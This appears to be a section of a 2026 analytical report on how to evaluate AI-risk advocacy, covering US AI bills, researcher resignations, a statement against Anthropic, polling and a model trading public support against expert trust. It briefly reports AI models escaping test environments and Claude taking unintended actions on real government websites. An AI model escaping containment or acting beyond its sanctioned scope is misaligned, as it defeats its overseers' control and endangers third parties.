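| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Summary of a revised version published on 19 November | No binding federal safety standards | Mythos, and the need for national rules |
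| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced on 3 December | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Warnings from experts and executives, and AI agents that escaped control |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | AI incidents and experts' warnings |

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Representative Lori Trahan credited an AI model, Mythos, rather than an advocate, with showing "in an instant" how risky AI could be. According to Bullock, her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had spent months trying to find a Democrat to join him. So Mythos may explain why Trahan signed on, but it can't explain why Obernolte wanted a federal bill. When the two made their case together in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for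 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they mentioned Trump's order and the state laws, but no open letter.

One open letter about their draft asked for something that later happened. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators from both parties wrote to Congress to demand that it remove that provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). By December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws.

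The order of events makes it unlikely that the letter was enough on its own to change the bill. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the first FRONTIER Act after the letter arrived, and Obernolte's office still promised a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan published the summary of the revised version in November, after Democrats had won the midterm elections and without Obernolte as a formal partner. Unions and consumer groups had also been objecting since June. Axios had predicted that a Democratic House would make fewer concessions on state rules, so the election and the loss of a Republican partner are probably better explanations than the letter, though the letter may have added to the pressure.

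Companies and advocacy groups were trying to influence the same legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The leak lets an evaluator check whether any of that bill's wording turns up in later bills. Public praise is less informative. Capitol Releases reproduces endorsements of the FRONTIER Act from groups such as Fathom. Fathom's chief executive favors independent verification of AI companies, as the bill does. Fathom may have shaped the bill or may simply have liked it. In either case, both Fathom and the sponsors gain from appearing together.

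Senator Adam Schiff comes closest to crediting AI risk advocacy. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, written on 13 September, the same month as the widely noticed resignations, Schiff (2026) said that Congress must heed that week's warnings. But he also wrote that he had been learning about AI for four years and hearing about "the existential threat to humankind" for years. Some of his colleagues had also started work on AI safety before the September warnings. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week, and senators seldom negotiate such a bill in a few days.

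If years of conversations prepared Schiff to act, no single letter will get much credit in a process-tracing study, even if advocates as a group deserve a lot. Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to judge organizations over many years, by their strategy, connections and ability to adapt, instead of scoring separate acts. That is sensible advice for a donor choosing between the Center for AI Safety and another group, but it doesn't help an author decide whether to keep a sentence about airstrikes in an op-ed.

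The SAFE AI Act offers a better chance to trace a particular statement. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Don Beyer mentions "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" but names none of them, and Jacobs talks about models that break out of test environments. But according to Hashim and colleagues, the Act is the first bill to deal directly with "pacing". It would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. *Pacing the Frontier* had asked in July for the tools to do something similar. If Beyer's staff have drafts from the spring, an evaluator could check whether they already included the pacing clause.

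## Weighing gains against losses: the resignations and open statement of autumn 2026

Over ten weeks in autumn 2026, two employees of AI companies publicly resigned, Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow, and the Center for AI Safety organized a statement against Anthropic. An evaluator can still collect evidence about these episodes of a kind that nobody collected in 2023. Even with complete evidence, people would have to decide how much loss of researchers' trust a gain in public support would justify.

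### Four warnings in ten weeks

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. He also didn't think private companies should decide alone whether to build such systems.

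According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but feared that racing would force companies to cut corners. Giving up the shares is evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence that the warning helped.

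The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for superintelligence. Lichtenberg reported that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell." *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI, a columnist wrote in Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026).

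Some critics disliked the warning itself. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon hadn't told people what to do about the danger. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed.

Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press. In an interview later that month, Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei replied that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost at once. That account comes from *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* by Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), who signed the November statement against the company and so is not a neutral witness.

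David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and thought AI companies needed the rigor of nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which guarantees periodic failures, and that these are growing as its systems get more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson was criticizing how a company works, so he might persuade people who find talk of extinction absurd.

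On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. An evaluator could judge this appeal by counting departures, but people also leave for other reasons, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November may have given some of its employees enough money to leave.

The Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first," has weakened its safety pledges, and "is not a safe AI company." *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) says the center was referring partly to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 by 24 November (Hiscott and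 Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company wanted a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

The signatures show that people were willing to criticize Anthropic together, but not that they fear extinction, which the statement doesn't mention. Thomas Dietterich signed, although he had objected to surveying researchers on the probability of extinction. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed.

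### What else happened that autumn

| Date in 2026 | Event | Why it complicates the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that models escaped from testing | People may have been worried before Coxon resigned |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes result | AI looks more powerful on the day of Coxon's post |
| By 15 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and heads of AI companies call for a slowdown | Either could raise worry in the same week |
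| Early October | OpenAI delays a model over safety concerns | The delay coincides with Robinson's essay |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases hundreds of mathematical results | AI again looks more powerful, two days before Bengio's appeal |
| 9 October | Anthropic reports unintended actions by its models | The company itself supplies evidence of danger |
| 3 November | US midterm elections | A new Congress could change policy without any open statement |
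| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | The listing is news in itself and prompted the statement |

The Navier–Stokes problem is a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science. Someone who grew more afraid of AI that week may have been reacting to the result or to Coxon, or may have found Coxon more believable because of the result. Daily polls couldn't separate these explanations. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81* that attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, but also gave some credit to the chief executives who called for a slowdown.

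October is even more crowded, with Robinson's essay, the mathematics release, Bengio's appeal and Anthropic's report all coming out within seven days. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled a post about the mathematics *The Mathocalypse*. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, in ways nobody intended. A skeptic might find that admission more convincing than any resignation. A poll in mid-October would measure the combined effect of these events.

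The elections mainly make it harder to judge effects on policy. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills and children, according to the law firm WilmerHale. If the Congress that meets in January passes an AI law, the Democrats' victory may be a better explanation than Coxon's resignation.

An evaluator who wants to use Anthropic's share price to measure the November statement's effect would first have to check how other AI companies' shares moved over the same days. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and ended its first day at about $1.76 trillion, which suggests that the statement didn't frighten investors away. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, which a supporter of the statement could cite as a delayed success.

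Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues that Coxon's message was old but people were now scared enough to believe it. Lichtenberg points to the backlash against data centers, which most Americans came to oppose in February and March. He also mentions the "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start by chance, for example because X's algorithm favors an early post, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If chance explains much of Coxon's reach, the next person who resigns can't count on reaching as many people.

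### Which polls came before and after Coxon

| Poll | Interviews | Timing relative to 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | Before, by about 11 months |
| Registered voters, reported by Jain | Completed in early June 2026 | Before |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | Before |
| Quinnipiac University, and Economist/YouGov | September 2026 | After only if the first interview took place after the 8th |
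| AP-NORC | Late September 2026 | After |
| Ipsos | October 2026 | After |
| Jones | Daily since April 2024 | Before and after |

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes the Yahoo News poll question closest to Coxon's claim. YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent chose "somewhat" or "very" likely. Repeating the question with the same sample size could reliably detect a change of about 4.7 points, but that change would reflect more than a year of news.

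Jones's daily survey allows a closer comparison, since at 11 interviews a day it would have collected about 970 between 9 September and 5 December. An evaluator who compared these with interviews from the previous 88 days could detect a change of about 6.4 points or more in support for AI development. But the earlier period includes the models' escapes in July, and the later one includes almost everything else in the table of events.

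### What an evaluator can and can't estimate

Attention is the easiest effect to estimate. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the following day, although that figure includes views from outside the United States and may include repeat views. To estimate the effect on news coverage, an evaluator could count the articles about extinction that week, subtract the number in an ordinary week, and check how many of the extra articles name Coxon. The post also prompted Sanders to speak that week, since he said he agreed with Coxon. It may have done less to prompt the bill, because he had already been calling for AI regulation.

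The effect on public support can only be bounded. Suppose that half of American adults heard about Coxon. In the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, reading a whole op-ed raised agreement by about 20 points, and about half of the effect lasted. A lasting gain of 10 points is therefore a generous upper limit for people who mostly saw a headline. If the warning instead irritated people, it might have lowered their support by 2 points. The national change would then lie between

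*0.5 × (−2) = −1 point*

and

*0.5 × 10 = 5 points*

These limits depend on guesses about how many people heard and how they reacted, so a survey asking whether people had heard of Coxon would improve them.

The effect on researchers' trust is unknown because, as far as we know, nobody asked the same researchers about it before and after. For this calculation, we assume a loss of between 0 and 10 points. Ten points is about the size of the largest shift between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys.

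Bengio's appeal could distort a survey of company researchers even if it changed nobody's opinion. If 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers fear extinction and 60 of those 300 leave, the share of researchers who fear it falls from 30 to about 26 percent. An evaluator who surveyed only the remaining staff might conclude that the warnings had backfired.

The November statement's signatories wanted people to trust Anthropic less, so a fall in trust would be a success for them. But Coxon's warning was more believable because Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, confirmed it. If the statement convinced people that Anthropic's employees talk about danger to sell their product, it also made some of the most useful witnesses for AI risk advocacy less credible. Nobody has measured whether that happened.

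### When a gain outweighs a loss

To combine the two effects, an evaluator has to state how many points of public support one point of researchers' trust is worth. Call that number *w*. Then

*net effect = gain in support − w × loss of trust*

If an episode adds 2 points of support and costs 5 points of trust, the net effect is 2 − 5*w*, where *w* is how many points of support someone thinks a point of trust is worth. The net effect is zero when *w* is 0.4, so the episode is harmful on balance if *w* is higher and helpful if it is lower.

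The real gain and loss are uncertain, so the next table uses the full ranges, from −1 to 5 points for the gain in support and from 0 to 10 for the loss of trust. The last column assumes that all values in each range are equally likely and that the gain and loss are independent.

| Value of a point of trust (*w*) | Worst case | Middle of both ranges | Best case | Chance that the episode helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
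| 0 | −1 | +2 | +5 | 83% |
| 0.1 | −2 | +1.5 | +5 | 75% |
| 0.4 | −5 | 0 | +5 | 50% |
| 1 | −11 | −3 | +5 | 21% |
| 2 | −21 | −8 | +5 | 10% |

The episode could have helped or hurt, whatever value an evaluator chooses for *w*. Even an evaluator who doesn't care about researchers' trust can't rule out harm, because the warning may have lowered public support.

Better data would help more than the table suggests. If repeated surveys of the same 2,000 researchers since August had shown that trust fell by no more than 2 points, the chance that the episode helped would be 67 percent instead of 21 percent, with *w* at 1.

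### Public support or expert trust?

Advocates who want new laws have good reason to give public support the most weight. Legislators answer to voters, and many AI researchers work for companies that the laws would restrict. The public would also bear the risk, so advocates may think its consent matters more than the approval of a few thousand specialists. Ordinary people can sometimes get results without experts. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count Lichtenberg cites.

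But a point of support is worth little if people don't act on it. In the 2025 Yahoo News poll, most respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles describes people who read a warning about extinction and, within the hour, ask a chatbot to draft an email.

One argument for giving expert trust the most weight is the way Coxon's warning spread. The Fox News columnist called him "a guy no one's ever heard of," and he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, but Hubinger and two other safety researchers at the company vouched for what he wrote. If they had ridiculed it, reporters might have dropped the story within a day. Experts also advise officials and write technical standards, and those who build AI can refuse to work on a system they consider dangerous.

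Someone who cares only about public support should still give expert trust some weight. If losing a point of researchers' trust now will later lower public support by 0.3 points, because fewer experts will vouch for the next warning, then *w* should be at least 0.3. The evaluator must exclude that later fall from the estimated gain in support, or they will count it twice.

These arguments support giving expert trust more weight for a technical claim that the public can't check, and less for a campaign on an issue that voters already understand, such as electricity bills. Coxon's claim was technical, so giving expert trust almost no weight is hard to defend.

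### How long the effects last

A short-lived gain can be worth less than a small loss that lasts. Suppose that a warning raises public support by 2 points for one year and lowers researchers' trust by 1 point for five years. With *w* at 0.4, the total over the five years is

*2 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 × 5 = 0*

An evaluator who stopped after the first year would count a gain of 1.6 and miss the other four years of lost trust. Stopping early can also hide a benefit. The new Congress won't meet until January 2027, so anyone who judges the autumn's warnings by laws passed before then will find no benefit.

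Coxon's warning also has a date attached. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, many people may remember it as a failed prophecy, although he wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone by then. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Take the figure as exactly 10 percent, and compare Hubinger with a skeptic who says zero. Someone who thought each equally likely to be right should, after a decade without extinction, still give Hubinger

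*0.9/(0.9 + 1) ≈ 47 percent*

So Hubinger should lose very little credibility if humanity survives. In practice he may lose much more, because people tend to remember the headline and forget the probability.

### Why organizers tend to favor acting

Organizers see signatures more easily than lost trust, and supporters write to them more than skeptics do. Organizers can therefore overestimate the benefits of a warning even when they are trying to be fair.

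A second bias arises when several people could each issue the same warning. Suppose that a statement would lower support for AI regulation by 1 point, and that ten organizers independently estimate its effect. Their estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each will publish the statement if their own estimate is above zero, which happens 31 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten publishes is

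*1 − 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.98*

On average, those who choose to publish will expect a gain of about 1.3 points. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if nobody is vain or dishonest, the person who acts is likely to be one of those who most overestimated the benefits.

If the ten organizers shared their estimates and published only when the average was above zero, the chance of publishing the harmful statement would fall to about 6 percent. The Center for AI Safety could do something similar by asking people who declined to sign its last statement to estimate the effects of its next one before publishing it. Sharing estimates helps less when the organizers all have the same friends and read the same praise, because they tend to make the same mistakes.
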